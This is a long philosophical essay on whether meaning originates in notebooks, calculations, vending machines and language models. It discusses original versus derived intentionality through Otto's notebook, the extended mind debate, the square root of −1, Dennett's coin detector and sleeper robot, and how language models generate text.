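# Where meaning comes from in notebooks, design software and generative AI

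## What it means for a thing to have meaning of its own

Intentionality is the philosophers' word for being about something. A belief can be about icebergs and a film can be about Paris, but icebergs and Paris are not about anything (Dennett and Haugeland 1987, *Intentionality*). Minds are not the only things with this property. The blue stripe on a street map is about a river, and the needle of a petrol gauge is about the fuel in the tank (Speaks 2007, *Intentionality*). Philosophers now dispute whether chatbots' sentences are about things in the way a person's thoughts are, in the way a gauge is, or not at all.

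The semantic content of a word, sentence or inner state is what it says or stands for, and this determines when it is true or correct. Cappelen and Dever (2021), in *Making AI Intelligible*, compare a sock with the sentence "The Eiffel Tower is in Paris". Nothing would make the sock true or false, but the sentence is true if the tower is in Paris and false if it is anywhere else. Content is not quite the same as reference, the relation between a word and the particular thing or kind it picks out. "Zeus" picks out nobody but still has meaning; on a common view, it has a content that fails to determine a reference. "Creature with a heart" and "creature with a kidney" differ in meaning even though they are true of exactly the same animals.

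Intentionality, or being about something, is only loosely connected with intending to do something. An intention to finish an article by Friday has intentionality because it is about a future action, but the belief that the article is dull has it too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intentionality* also stresses that intending is only one of many mental states that are about things. A petrol gauge is about fuel without intending anything. So whether a program's output is about something is a different question from whether the program has plans, although on some theories the answer to the first depends on the second.

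### Original and derived intentionality

Franz Brentano revived the medieval term "intentionality" in 1874 and held that all mental states have it and nothing else does. Maps and gauges seem to be clear counterexamples. Philosophers usually defend his claim by distinguishing original from derived intentionality. A thing has derived intentionality if its content comes from how people use, read or design it. It has original intentionality if its content does not come from anyone's interpretation, convention or prior thought.

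Dennett and Haugeland illustrate derived intentionality with a line of ink marks, "Napoleon was exiled to Elba". The marks are about Napoleon because they have a role in a language whose users have beliefs about Napoleon and want to communicate them. On the traditional view, the same holds for a computer that stores a whole encyclopedia of such lines and answers typed questions, even if a naive user might think a person was replying. The computer is still a tool-like artefact, an object made to store, show or compute under its user's direction, and its answers mean what its makers and users take them to mean. Dennett and Haugeland call this line of thought persuasive but "not really an argument". It is also disputed whether anything, including human thought, has original intentionality.

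Speaks defines original intentionality as intentionality that one cannot explain by pointing to some other thing with intentionality. This leaves room for an explanation by causes or functions, and most recent philosophers have looked for one. Some writers prefer the word "intrinsic". *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing* (2026), a paper on agency in language models, uses that word and leaves open whether physical processes could give rise to such intentionality.

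A second distinction is between a vehicle and its content. The vehicle is the physical thing that carries the content, such as ink on a page, a voltage in a circuit, or a vector (a list of numbers) that a computer holds while it runs a neural network. Egan's *A Deflationary Account of Mental Representation* illustrates the difference with an adding machine. Two physical states of the machine cause a third, and an interpretation maps the first two onto the numbers 2 and 3 and the third onto 5. The numbers belong to the interpretation and play no part in the causing. Egan adds that a state has content only if there is some condition under which it represents accurately, and so some possibility that it misrepresents. This requirement matters a good deal for machines.

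Research on AI often blurs the two. Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues (2025) note in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* that "feature" sometimes means a component inside a network and sometimes the thing in the world that the component is supposed to stand for, such as the Golden Gate Bridge. "Representation" is also ambiguous. Landau and Keren (2026) write in *The Concept of Representation in ML* that in machine learning it usually means any internal encoding that helps with a task. Engineers can use the word that way without a theory of what determines the encoding's content.

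### Four senses of originating content

The claim that a machine originates content can mean at least four things:

1. It produces a string of words that nobody has produced before.
2. It produces information that nobody had.
3. It introduces a new name or convention.
4. It has content that no interpreter supplies.

Only the fourth is original intentionality, and a machine can do the first two without it. Cappelen and Dever give a short program that tests whether a number is prime by trying to divide it by the smaller whole numbers from 2 upwards. If none divides it evenly, the program prints the number followed by "is a prime number". If someone runs it on a number so large that nobody has tested it, the output is a new string and carries new information. But a programmer typed the words, and English speakers had already settled what they mean. Cappelen and Dever give the computation a larger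 role. They say the output means that the number is prime because the program prints it only after failing to find a divisor, and being prime means having no such divisor, but a programmer also chose that test.

Being new and having original content are separate properties. Suppose a program strings random syllables together to make street names, and the town council decides which street gets which name. The names are new, but their reference comes entirely from the council. A child who thinks that it is raining has a thought that billions of people have had before, yet if any thought has original content, that one does.

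### Words, inner states and speakers

Meaning in an AI system could belong to its output words, to its internal states, or to the system as a speaker that asserts, promises or lies. One of these can have meaning without the others. If a monkey at a keyboard happens to type a line of *Hamlet*, it is natural to say that the sentence means something but the monkey has said nothing.

In an invented dialogue, Cappelen and Dever consider a program that examines photographs of moles and prints "Malignancy chance = 73%". A sceptic proposes that the program itself says nothing and that its programmer is speaking through it. But the programmer could have set up the same internal result to print a verdict of second-degree murder. On the sceptic's proposal, the program would then be a very unreliable legal program instead of a medical one. The proposal also has trouble with a stop-sign detector whose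 only output is a blinking red light, since a programmer could privately decide, without touching the code, that the light means a giraffe is present. What the programmer has in mind does not seem enough to determine what the output means, at least where training has shaped the system to detect one thing and not another.

Speaking requires more than producing words with content. On the standard definition, to lie is to assert something one does not believe, and Williams and colleagues describe it as highly controversial whether even the most advanced models have beliefs or make assertions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes the same distinction, arguing that even if a model's words have truth conditions, it does not follow that the model has any mental states.

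Sceptics, and some of their opponents, have tested models' words against theories that philosophers built for thoughts. Grindrod (2024) argues in *Large language models and linguistic intentionality* that one should use theories of words instead, because words depend on a language that already exists. This is also true of human words, since no sound is about rain by its own nature. Unlike Grindrod, Hattiangadi and Schoubye (2025) conclude in *The Outputs of Large Language Models are Meaningless* that models' outputs have no meaning, but they agree that marks and sounds have significance only through arbitrary conventions. If a model's words had to be independent of convention to be meaningful, human words would fail as well. A model's words should therefore be compared with human words, and its inner states with human thoughts.

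The fairer comparison does not by itself show that the model's words have meaning. Grindrod repeats Hilary Putnam's example of an ant whose trail in the sand happens to trace out a sentence about Nero. The trail matches the shape of the sentence, but the ant has not used the sentence. Whoever or whatever produces the words must have some connection to the language they belong to.

### Five accounts of what fixes content

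One candidate for the source of meaning is the speaker's intentions. On the account Speaks sets out, what a speaker means on an occasion depends on the belief she intends to bring about in her audience through their recognition of that intention. What an expression means in a community then depends on what its members mean, or would mean, by using it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye add that intentions determine which conventions apply. "There is something in the boot" concerns footwear in Canada and may concern a car in Britain, so the speaker's intention settles which English she is speaking, within the limits of what her audience could work out. Critics reply that people also use language in private thought, with no audience to influence. And since the account explains the meaning of words in terms of thoughts, another theory is needed to explain the meaning of thoughts.

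A reader who has just learned the name "Emperor Kanmu" can use it to talk about a man who lived in Japan more than a thousand years ago. On a causal-history account, the name refers to him through a chain of earlier uses, and the reader defers, which means using the name with whatever meaning it had for the people it came from. For inner states, the simplest causal theory is that a state represents whatever causes it. This theory has trouble explaining errors. If a horse in poor light triggers the state that dogs normally trigger, it is unclear why the state represents dogs rather than dogs-or-horses-in-poor-light. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, and Landau and Keren treat it as a test that any theory of content has to meet.

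Teleosemantics holds that a state's content depends on its function, which is what it was selected or trained to do. This explains how a state can be wrong. If its function is to indicate dogs, it is in error when a horse triggers it, however often that happens. Egan objects that functions are not definite enough to settle content. The state that triggers a frog's tongue might have the function of indicating flies, frog food, or small dark moving things, and teleosemanticists have defended all three answers. Another objection is Swampman, an exact copy of a person created by accident when lightning strikes. Teleosemantics implies that Swampman would have no thoughts, because it has no history to give its states functions. Nicholas Shea accepts that this would be true at first, but argues that Swampman's states could soon acquire functions through learning from feedback. His version is relevant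 to neural networks, which have no evolutionary past but do have a history of training.

It is hard to see how addition or democracy could cause a state in the way a dog can. According to conceptual-role theories, a word or inner state gets its content from its connections with others, namely which thoughts lead to it and what one infers from it. In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, Chalmers (2025) judges that theories based on use handle abstract concepts better than causal theories do, but often leave several interpretations possible. The approach is appealing for systems that learn mainly from relations among words, though Hattiangadi and Schoubye deny that such relations are enough.

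Interpretationists hold that a system has beliefs and intentions if ascribing them explains its behaviour well. Chalmers recounts a 1974 thought experiment by David Lewis in which an interpreter knows every physical fact about a man called Karl and has to work out what he believes, desires and means. Donald Davidson had limited the interpreter's evidence to behaviour, and Daniel Dennett's "intentional stance" is a related view. Interpretationists can deny that the interpreter's role in their theory makes all content derived, because what counts is how well the ascription would explain the behaviour, whether or not anybody makes it.

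### How a language model produces text

Different facts about a machine matter to each of these accounts, so it helps to know what a language model does. It is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. Developers train the network to predict text. *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the main steps. Software first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words; for GPT-4, "metaphysics" becomes "met", "aph" and "ysics". The network then assigns each token a vector. Training moves the vectors of words that occur in similar contexts closer together, so "age" ends up near "epoch" and far from "coffee".

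A single fixed vector for "bank" would not distinguish a river bank from a lender. The network therefore adjusts each vector in the light of the surrounding text, a step known as attention. As Grindrod explains it, the network scores how much each context token matters to the token in hand by taking the dot product of their vectors, that is, by multiplying matching entries and adding up the results. It rescales the scores so that they sum to 1 and uses them as weightings in a sum:

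new vector = a₁v₁ + a₂v₂ + … + aₙvₙ

Here each v is the vector of a context token and each a is its rescaled score. The network applies further transformations to the vectors before each of these uses, and training adjusts those transformations too. It repeats this procedure over many layers and ends with a probability for every token in its vocabulary.

During training, an algorithm compares the model's probabilities for the next token with the token that came next in a human document, then changes the weights slightly to make that token more probable in that context. It repeats this an enormous number of times. The largest version of Llama 2, a model from 2023, has 70 billion weights, and its developers trained it on 2 trillion tokens. To produce text, the finished model takes a user's words and computes probabilities for the next token. Software then picks a token, adds it to the end,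 and runs the model again on the longer text. Most chatbots also get further training, often with rewards for answers that people judge good.

Hattiangadi and Schoubye argue that a model has no information about the things words refer to, because it is trained on text alone. Grindrod replies that the training task does not show that a model is insensitive to meaning, since the vectors it produces also work well in translation and other tasks that depend on meaning. This reply is enough to reject the quick inference that a model's words mean nothing because it only predicts the next word, but it does not show what, if anything, determines the content of the vectors. Some newer models also take images as input, so the premise that models are trained on text alone does not hold for all of them.

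### Four test questions

Four questions help to tell content that a machine originates from content that it passes on. Few cases turn on all of them.

One test of whether a thing has meaning of its own is whether its content would change if people read it differently. If English speakers started using "prime" to mean "even", the prime-testing program would begin printing falsehoods with no change inside the computer, so its words have derived content. A person's words would change meaning in the same way, so the test is more informative about inner states than about words.

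A thing can be wrong only by some standard of correctness, which may come from a designer's purpose, the conventions of English or a history of training. Without such a standard, nothing counts as a mistake, and by Egan's requirement the thing has no content.

One test of whether a state has meaning of its own is whether that meaning helps explain what the system does. Researchers can train a small program, called a probe, to read information from a network's vectors, but the network may not use that information. Chalmers therefore considers both what activates a state and what effects the state has. If a vector is active when cats are present, that is some evidence that it represents cats. The evidence is stronger if amplifying the vector makes the system talk about cats or seek them out.

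One test of whether a system has meaning of its own is whether that meaning could have arisen without human text. A language model learns from sentences that people wrote and meant, so whatever content its words have may come from those people. A system that had never been exposed to human language could not have inherited content this way, though the goals its designers set for it might still be a source.

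## Otto's notebook and the mathematician's pencil and paper

A notebook is an easy first case because hardly anyone thinks ink means something on its own. Still, philosophers have argued since the 1990s over whether a notebook can be part of its owner's mind, and where the ink's meaning comes from became one of the main disputes.

### Otto and Inga

In *The Extended Mind*, Clark and Chalmers (1998) describe two people who want to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art. Inga remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street and walks there. Otto has Alzheimer's disease and writes whatever he learns in a notebook that he carries everywhere. He looks up the museum's address in it and walks there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she searched her memory. Clark and Chalmers argue that Otto also believed it before he opened the notebook, because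 the entry guides his actions as a memory guides hers. If so, the ink is part of his belief. The extended mind thesis is the general claim that things outside a person's body can be parts of that person's mind.

The example rests on what philosophers now call the parity principle. According to this principle, if part of the world works in a way that we would readily count as thinking had it happened in someone's head, it is part of the thinking. Clark and Chalmers apply this to the video game Tetris, in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. David Kirsh and Paul Maglio calculated that turning a shape 90 degrees in the imagination takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while turning it on the screen takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players often turn a shape on the screen to find out whether it will fit. Clark and Chalmers suggest that we would count the turning as thinking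 if a brain implant did it, and they see no difference between the implant and the button except location.

Not every notebook qualifies. Clark and Chalmers pick out four features of Otto's:

1. He rarely acts without consulting it when it is relevant.
2. He can get at the information easily.
3. He accepts what he finds there automatically.
4. He consciously accepted the information at some earlier time, and it is there because he did.

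They are unsure about the last, since people may acquire some beliefs without noticing. A guidebook that a tourist opens once would not qualify. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) argues that a well-used language model does not qualify either, because its users should check its answers.

None of these conditions concerns where the entry's meaning comes from. Clark and Chalmers also imagine Twin Otto, who is physically the same as Otto from the skin inwards but once wrote "51st Street" by mistake. He walks to 51st Street, and they conclude that he believes the museum is there. The example is good evidence that the entry affects what Otto does, but it does so because Otto can read.

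### How the address gets its meaning

The entry's meaning depends on several things outside the ink. By the conventions of decimal notation, the shapes "5" and "3" together stand for fifty-three. New Yorkers use "53rd Street" to name a particular street. Otto chose those words and put them next to the museum's name to record what he had learned, so they give the museum's address rather than a friend's. The entry is therefore true if the museum is on that street and false if it is not.

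Otto could change what an entry means without changing the marks on the page. If he worried about thieves, he might always write street numbers two lower than the real ones, so his entry for the museum would be "51st Street". It would look exactly like Twin Otto's entry, but Otto's would be correct and Twin Otto's would be wrong. English speakers could also change the meaning by swapping the names of 51st and 53rd Streets.

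Clark and Chalmers do not need to deny any of this, because the extended mind thesis is about where the vehicles of thought can be. According to Piredda (2017), *The Mark of the Cognitive and the Coupling-Constitution Fallacy*, Otto's and Inga's beliefs have the same content, the museum's address, and differ only in their vehicles, which are paper for him and biological memory for her.

### The objection from non-derived content

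Adams and Aizawa (2001) hold in *The bounds of cognition* that a state or process is cognitive, that is, part of thinking, remembering or perceiving, only if it involves non-derived content. The content of printed words is derived, because they mean what they do by convention, whereas a brain state can be part of the thought that the cat is on the mat without any convention making it so. Inga's memory has non-derived content and Otto's notes do not, so on this view his notes are neither beliefs nor memories.

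Adams and Aizawa accept the parity principle and allow that thinking could extend beyond the body, as digestion does in spiders that inject enzymes into their prey and suck out the result. They therefore do not object to the notebook simply for being outside the skull, but they argue that thinking does not in fact extend beyond the body. Their second condition concerns the kind of process involved. Human memory follows regularities, such as better recall for the first and last items in a list, and they doubt that any interesting regularities also cover people using address books, photo albums and strings tied round fingers.

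The weak point in Adams and Aizawa's argument is non-derived content. They mention several theories of how brain states get it, including Fodor's causal theory and Ruth Millikan's selection-based theory, but do not commit to any. Menary (2010), in *The holy grail of cognitivism*, complains that their argument relies on a theory that nobody has yet produced. Daniel Dennett goes further and doubts that anything has non-derived content. Adams and Aizawa could reply that we may know brain states do not get their meaning from convention without knowing how they do get it. That seems right, but it leaves them without a test for whether a disputed object has non-derived content.

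### The pencil that thought 2 + 2 = 4

*Defending the Bounds of Cognition*, by Adams and Aizawa, begins with a joke. Why did the pencil think that 2 + 2 = 4? Because it was coupled to the mathematician. They accuse Clark of inferring that an object is part of someone's thinking from the person's close interaction with it, which they call the coupling-constitution fallacy. Nerve cells are coupled to the muscles they control but are not parts of those muscles. Their earlier paper gave the example of a thermostat, in which a metal strip controls the heating by expanding. The expansion affects the whole room but happens only in the strip.

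Clark (2010), in *Coupling, Constitution, and the Cognitive Kind*, answers with a parody in which a V4 neuron, a cell in the part of the brain that handles vision, thinks there is a spiral pattern because it is coupled to a monkey. This is just as absurd, yet the neuron really is part of the system with which the monkey sees. Clark concludes that it makes no sense to ask whether a pencil or a neuron thinks, only whether it is part of something that does. He and Chalmers proposed their conditions on the notebook to answer the second question. Zed Adams and Maher, in *Cognitive Spread*, agree that the main argument for the extended mind does not commit the fallacy, but they think it leaves open when thinking spreads across two closely connected things. They suggest that the system as a whole must take responsibility for what it means.

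Clark also replies that even if every thinking system needs some non-derived content, it does not follow that each of its parts does. He imagines Martians whose brains store pictures of pages they have seen and who can later recall and read them. We would surely count the stored pictures as part of a Martian's memory, although they are only pictures of conventional writing. Clark sees no reason to treat Otto's pages differently, since Otto's brain supplies non-derived content whenever he reads them.

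Clark had earlier pointed out that people sometimes work out a problem by imagining two overlapping circles, with the overlap standing for what two sets have in common. He argued that the overlap has its meaning by convention, but that imagining the circles is certainly thinking. Adams and Aizawa answer that a convention can be part of the history of a mental image without being what gives the image its content. Nobody could have pictured a car before someone invented cars, but a mental picture of a car does not mean *car* by convention. They add that people can set up a convention only for signs they can pick out, such as a yellow flag that a town agrees will mean surrender. People cannot pick out a pattern of firing in someone's brain and agree on what it will mean.

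Menary thinks this misses what matters about the circles. The imagined overlap is useful in reasoning about sets only because it means what the overlap on paper means, and that meaning is public. Similarly, he says, a person can think in English that the Harbour Bridge looks beautiful this morning and then say so aloud, with the same content both times. Menary reports that Adams and Aizawa agree, in *The value of cognitivism in thinking about extended cognition* (2010), that derived and non-derived representations can have the same content and differ only in how they get it. Menary concludes that the distinction therefore cannot mark the boundary of thinking.

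This does not quite follow. A banknote printed by a forger is counterfeit even if it looks exactly like a real one. Adams and Aizawa can say that origin matters to thinking in a similar way, but they need to explain why, and the difference in memory regularities is a separate argument. It also does not help them with silent speech. If the words a person says to herself have only the meaning that English gives them, either derived content can be part of thinking or talking to oneself is not thinking.

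Menary's position is also more modest than the joke about the pencil suggests. In *Attacking The Bounds of Cognition* (2006), he says the dispute is over whether manipulating external vehicles is a cognitive process. He thinks it can be, but he does not think that tools are cognitive or that thinking begins in the head and then flows into a pencil.

The two sides nearly agree about the ink. Clark finds it compelling that the notebook's entries are conventional. He mentions a more radical possibility, that their role in guiding Otto might also give them intrinsic content, but his main argument does not depend on it. Aizawa (2010), in *The Boundaries Still Stand*, says that a theory would be close to refuted if it gave ordinary notebook entries non-derived content. So most of the dispute is over whether something with derived content can be part of a mind. Both sides can accept that the ink's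 meaning comes from English and from Otto rather than originating in the notebook, but if Clark is right, the notebook is also part of Otto's mind, and the meaning comes from another part of it.

### A long multiplication

Otto wrote only what he already knew. A person who calculates on paper can write down things that she does not know and may never think. Adams and Aizawa use the example of 347 × 957, which on paper looks like this:

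```
      347
    × 957
   ------
     2429     347 × 7
    17350     347 × 50
   312300     347 × 900
   ------
   332079
```

To get the top row of results, she multiplies 7 by 7 to get 49, writes 9 and carries 4. Then 7 times 4 is 28, plus the 4 makes 32, so she writes 2 and carries 3. Finally, 7 times 3 is 21, plus the 3 makes 24, which she writes in front. The page now shows 2,429, a number she never had to think of because she dealt only with small products and single digits. When she adds up the rows, she works column by column and again doesn't have to read any row as a whole.

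The row still stands for 2,429 because of the rules of decimal notation. If she had forgotten to carry the 4, she would have written 2389, and the row would have stood for 2,389, a number she neither thought of nor meant to write. So a mark can have definite content that was in nobody's mind, and that content can still be derived, because the conventions for numerals cover every string of digits, including those nobody has written yet.

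The word "derived" can cause confusion here, because people also say that a calculation derives its result. Aizawa separates the two senses with a machine that adds one stroke to any row of strokes. Given four strokes, it works out the next number, but the five strokes stand for five only because people agreed to count that way. Like the prime-testing program, the machine produces a new result in symbols whose meaning was already set. The woman did not know the answer until she had written "332079", but the meaning of that numeral does not come from her or the page.

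Philosophers also disagree about whether the mathematician's writing is part of her thinking. Menary points out that she could carry out the same steps on the same numerals in her head. He cites the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene, in whose model people supplement an inherited, approximate sense of quantity with learned number symbols. Adams and Aizawa reply that the written version also involves seeing the marks and moving the pencil. They add that even a machine that went through exactly the same steps as a human brain would not be thinking if its states had only derived content.

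Experiments suggest that notation shapes mathematical thinking. In a study by David Landy and Robert Goldstone, which Vold and Schlimm (2019) cite in *Extended mathematical cognition*, undergraduates made more mistakes with algebraic formulas when the spacing conflicted with the order of operations, for instance when the gaps around the multiplication signs were wider than those around the plus signs. People are also usually quicker to see that 42 is less than 53 than that it is less than 61, although 61 is further away, because they compare the tens and the units separately. These findings are not evidence that notation has meaning of its own, since a badly spaced formula means the same as a well-spaced one.

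### Symbols that came before their meaning

Vold and Schlimm look at cases in which the conventions were not yet in place, unlike in the multiplication. They accept Adams and Aizawa's condition for the sake of argument and try to show that some symbols on paper meet it, because mathematicians used them before anyone understood them.

Negative numbers are one example. Taking 6 from 2 has no result among the counting numbers, just as nobody can take 6 oranges from a pile of 2. Bookkeepers got by without negative numbers by writing debits and credits as ordinary numbers. Mathematicians wanted a theory in which subtraction always has a result, so they introduced the symbol "−4" with rules such as (−4) + 6 = 2. They only later treated the symbol as the name of a number.

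Their main example is the square root of −1. Subtracting 1 from both sides of *x*² + 1 = 0 gives *x*² = −1, but the square of any positive or negative number is positive. In the sixteenth century, the Italian algebraists Cardano and Bombelli accepted √−1 as a solution, although such an expression then seemed "as subtle as it is useless".

It turned out to be useful. Take the equation *x*³ = 15*x* + 4. The formula that algebraists had for equations of this kind gives

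*x* = ∛(2 + √−121) + ∛(2 − √−121)

which looks like nonsense. But suppose one calculates with √−1 as if it were a number whose square is −1. Then √−121 is 11√−1, and multiplying out shows that (2 + √−1)³ = 2 + 11√−1. The two cube roots are therefore 2 + √−1 and 2 − √−1. When one adds them, the strange parts cancel and leave *x* = 4. Anyone can check this answer, since 4³ is 64 and so is 15 × 4 + 4.

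Mathematicians gradually settled the rules for such expressions and shortened √−1 to *i*. They later explained it using pairs of ordinary numbers. Under the multiplication rule (*a*, *b*) × (*c*, *d*) = (*ac* − *bd*, *ad* + *bc*), the pair (0, 1) times itself is (−1, 0), so (0, 1) can stand for *i* and (−1, 0) for −1. Vold and Schlimm use the philosopher Sybille Krämer's term "operative writing" for cases like this, in which a symbol gets its content from its interaction with other symbols. They argue that the content of √−1 was not derived, because the people who introduced the symbol had no clear earlier thought from which it could have come.

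They also discuss non-Euclidean geometry. For centuries mathematicians tried to prove Euclid's postulate about parallel lines by assuming it was false and looking for a contradiction. Girolamo Saccheri was sure there was one. Every supposed contradiction turned out to rest on a mistake, and by the end of the nineteenth century mathematicians accepted the resulting systems as geometries in their own right.

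Vold and Schlimm expect Adams and Aizawa to reply that all these symbols have their content by convention. They answer that some mental images do too, and that one cannot assume without argument that only brain states have non-derived content. Their most interesting answer is that conventions can work in two ways. English speakers attached the word "dog" to something they could already think about. With √−1, there was no existing content to attach the symbol to, and its content emerged from the practice of using it.

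This difference is real, but it may not be enough. The expression √−1 already had meaning because its parts, the root sign and "−1", did. Together they describe a number that gives −1 when multiplied by itself. The algebraists had no idea which number that could be, or whether there was one. The shorter symbol *i* is a worse example for Vold and Schlimm, since on their own account mathematicians introduced it to abbreviate √−1, much as English speakers attached "dog" to dogs.

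They also describe the early stage in two ways that do not fit together well. They write that mathematicians later looked for ideas to fill the expressions with content, which suggests that there was none at first, but also that early users did not fully understand the content, which suggests that it was already there. If the expressions had no content at first, the later explanation with pairs of numbers looks like an interpretation that people supplied. If they had some, it presumably came from the old meanings of the signs and the rules for using them. The geometry case has a similar problem. Saccheri had to understand his assumption to look for a contradiction in it, so it had a meaning even though he was sure it was false.

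The rules are also conventions. Mathematicians could have used the same mark for something other than 1 and −1 whose square is +1, and a consistent number system does contain such a thing. The mark would then have had a different content. Aizawa defines derived content as conventional content, so by his definition the content of √−1 is derived. The example does refute the simpler idea that a public symbol's content must always copy what someone already had in mind. It does not defend Otto's notebook, because Otto understood every entry when he wrote it, and Vold and Schlimm do not offer it as a defence.

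### What the four questions show about the page

What Otto's entry and the rows in the multiplication mean would change if people read them differently, so both fail that test of having meaning of their own. Both can be wrong, but whether they are wrong depends on the language and notation people use, as well as on the location of the museum or the facts of arithmetic. Neither could have arisen without human writing. The best case for the notebook is that its content helps explain why Otto goes to 53rd Street and Twin Otto to 51st. That supports the case for the system made up of Otto and his notebook. When the notebook is closed and nobody is reading it, the meaning of its entries has no effect.

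It is harder to say whether the content of √−1 depends on how people read it. Changing the rules would change the content, but changing people's opinions would not. The equation above has the solution 4 whether algebraists think of √−1 as a number or as a useless trick. It is also partly unclear what makes a statement about √−1 wrong. People chose the rules but not everything that follows from them, and a whole community could make the same mistake about a consequence. There is less doubt about the role of human text, because √−1 came out of centuries of written algebra, even though no earlier author had explained what it meant.

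## A vending machine in Panama, and whether human meaning is derived too

A vending machine may seem a better candidate than a notebook for having meaning of its own, because it sorts coins with nobody watching and sometimes gets them wrong. In *Evolution, Error and Intentionality*, Dennett (1988) recalls offering Fodor such a machine as a simple example of misrepresentation. Fodor called it irrelevant because artefacts have only derived intentionality. Dennett agreed about the machine but thought that Fodor's own intentionality was derived too.

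### The coin detector

An American drinks machine contains a device for recognising US quarters. When a quarter goes in, the device normally enters a physical state that Dennett calls Q, and the machine accepts the coin. Q means something like "this is a US quarter". Some worthless metal discs, or slugs, also put the device into Q, and most people would call that an error.

The slug triggers Q by the same laws as the quarter, so physics alone doesn't make accepting it an error. One could describe the device as a detector of quarters-or-slugs that has worked perfectly. This is the disjunction problem again, but here it is easy to solve. Accepting a slug is a mistake because the people who design, own and use the machine want quarters.

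Suppose someone now ships the machine to Panama, where the local coin of the same value is the quarter-balboa. American mints struck the quarter-balboas of 1966 to 1984 from the same stock as US quarters, so they differ from quarters in design but not in weight, size or metal. Either coin therefore puts the machine into the same physical state. If a Panamanian company uses the machine to collect quarter-balboas, that state means "this is a quarter-balboa", and US quarters count as slugs.

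| Object inserted | What the device does | Verdict in the US | Verdict in Panama |
|---|---|---|---|
| US quarter | Accepts it | Correct | Error |
| Quarter-balboa | Accepts it | Error | Correct |
| Well-made slug | Accepts it | Error | Error |

The first coin in Panama is a harder case. Suppose the machine has a counter that reads 1,435,792 after ten years of American service, and nobody resets it. Dennett follows Ruth Millikan in saying that the meaning of the next acceptance depends on why the machine is there. If the holder of the local Pepsi-Cola franchise chose it for its ability to detect quarter-balboas, it correctly identifies the first one. If it arrived by accident, its first acceptance means nothing, though later ones will mean something once somebody puts the machine to use. Nobody could open the machine and tell which of these had happened.

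Nearly everyone agrees that the content is derived, because people can change it by changing what they use the machine for, without modifying the machine. Dennett (1993), in *Evolution, Teleology, Intentionality*, explains that he deliberately chose a mechanism too simple to argue about. He is challenging philosophers who think there are deeper facts about what people mean. They have to say what it is about a person that brings in such facts.

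Dennett gives a human parallel. Jones looks out of the window and thinks he sees a horse. Someone then moves him to a planet that has schmorses instead of horses. Schmorses are a different species, but only a trained biologist could tell them from horses. When Jones sees a schmorse, he may be wrongly thinking it is a horse or rightly thinking it is a schmorse. Believers in original intentionality hold that there is a fact about what he is thinking, whether or not anyone can discover it. Dennett thinks this question is like the one about the first coin in Panama and may have no answer.

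### The robot and the sleeper

The coin detector may be too crude to have meaning of its own, so Dennett considers more capable artefacts. One is the question-answering encyclopedia described earlier. People gave it its only goal, answering questions, so most people would call it just a tool. A chess computer has slightly more independent goals, since it works against its user, and some of its states are about positions on the board, but most people would still call it a tool or a toy.

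He then imagines that you want to see the twenty-fifth century and can do so only by sleeping in a refrigerated capsule until 2401. The capsule will need power and protection for about four hundred years, and you cannot count on your descendants to provide them. A fixed installation could not get out of the way if someone wanted to build a motorway through it. You therefore build a giant mobile robot to house the capsule.

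You will be unconscious, so the robot has to find energy, anticipate dangers and make plans that you never thought of. Other sleepers' robots may compete with it for supplies, so it also has to work out when to cooperate. It must monitor its own states, and it can report what it takes them to mean. Some of its projects may last a century, and some may harm you, for instance if another robot persuades it to give up its mission.

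If artefacts can have only derived intentionality, this robot's plans are about things only because of your purpose in building it. But Dennett points out that Richard Dawkins described people and other organisms similarly, as survival machines for their genes. Genes cannot act quickly or use information, but bodies with brains can, and they do so in ways that help the genes get copied. By the same reasoning, if the robot's intentionality comes from its sleeping owner, ours seems to come from our genes.

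Genes have purposes only metaphorically, and it would be odd if real thoughts got their meaning from a metaphor. Dennett therefore traces our intentionality to natural selection. Hearts pump blood and also make a rhythmic sound. They spread because of the pumping, so pumping is their function, although nothing represented that reason at the time. He holds that selection gave brain states functions in the same way, and that their content depends on those functions.

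### What the argument concludes

Dennett concludes that if no artefact, however sophisticated, can have more than derived intentionality, then people have only derived intentionality too. He still calls human intentionality real, and he says that people can represent their reasons and look ahead, which natural selection cannot do. Nor does he claim that the coin detector thinks. He rejects a difference in kind between people, whose meaning is supposedly their own, and artefacts, whose meaning comes from elsewhere. On his view, a shopping list in the head has no more original meaning than one on paper. If anything has original intentionality, he says, it is natural selection.

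One can accept the conditional and draw the opposite lesson. If human thoughts plainly have original content, then getting one's functions from something else does not rule it out, and the robot might have it too. Fred Dretske took a position close to this. He told Dennett that an artefact could not have original intentionality when it was created but could acquire it by learning. Fodor objected that this requires a sharp line between a learning period, in which a state cannot yet be wrong, and a later period in which it can. Dennett added that if learning can give a state a function of its own, the trial and error of evolution should be able to do so too. Dretske's idea will matter for neural networks, which get most of their abilities from training.

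Dennett also concludes that content is sometimes indeterminate. Many animals, from fish to humans, have brain circuits that respond to vertically symmetrical patterns. Valentino Braitenberg suggested that this is because, before there were buildings, such a pattern usually meant that another animal was facing the viewer. The circuit's signal might mean "vertical symmetry", "someone is looking at you" or "predator", and in Dennett's view no further fact settles which. He says the same about an imaginary people who use the word "glug" for the explosive gas in their marshes, which has always been methane. If they call acetylene "glug", there may be no fact about whether they are wrong.

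Many people find this hard to accept about their own thoughts. Saul Kripke wrote that it would be bizarre to lack direct knowledge that one means plus by "plus". The glug example is convincing, but it shows less than Dennett needs. It can be undecided whether a word applies to acetylene even though the word definitely does not apply to water. Original content could also leave some cases undecided, so finding such cases in human thought does not show that its content is derived.

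### Two ways of being derived

*The Original/Derived Distinction in Criticisms of EMH* (2009) quotes John Haugeland's short argument that some intentionality must be original. A photocopy gets its image from something else, and even if that is another photocopy, the chain must end in something that isn't one. Dennett agrees that the chain ends, but thinks it ends in a process that represents nothing.

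Aizawa and Adams answered Dennett in 2005. His discussion can suggest at least four different claims:

1. Humans lack original intentionality.
2. Humans have only derived intentionality.
3. There is no distinction between original and derived intentionality.
4. Nothing has original intentionality.

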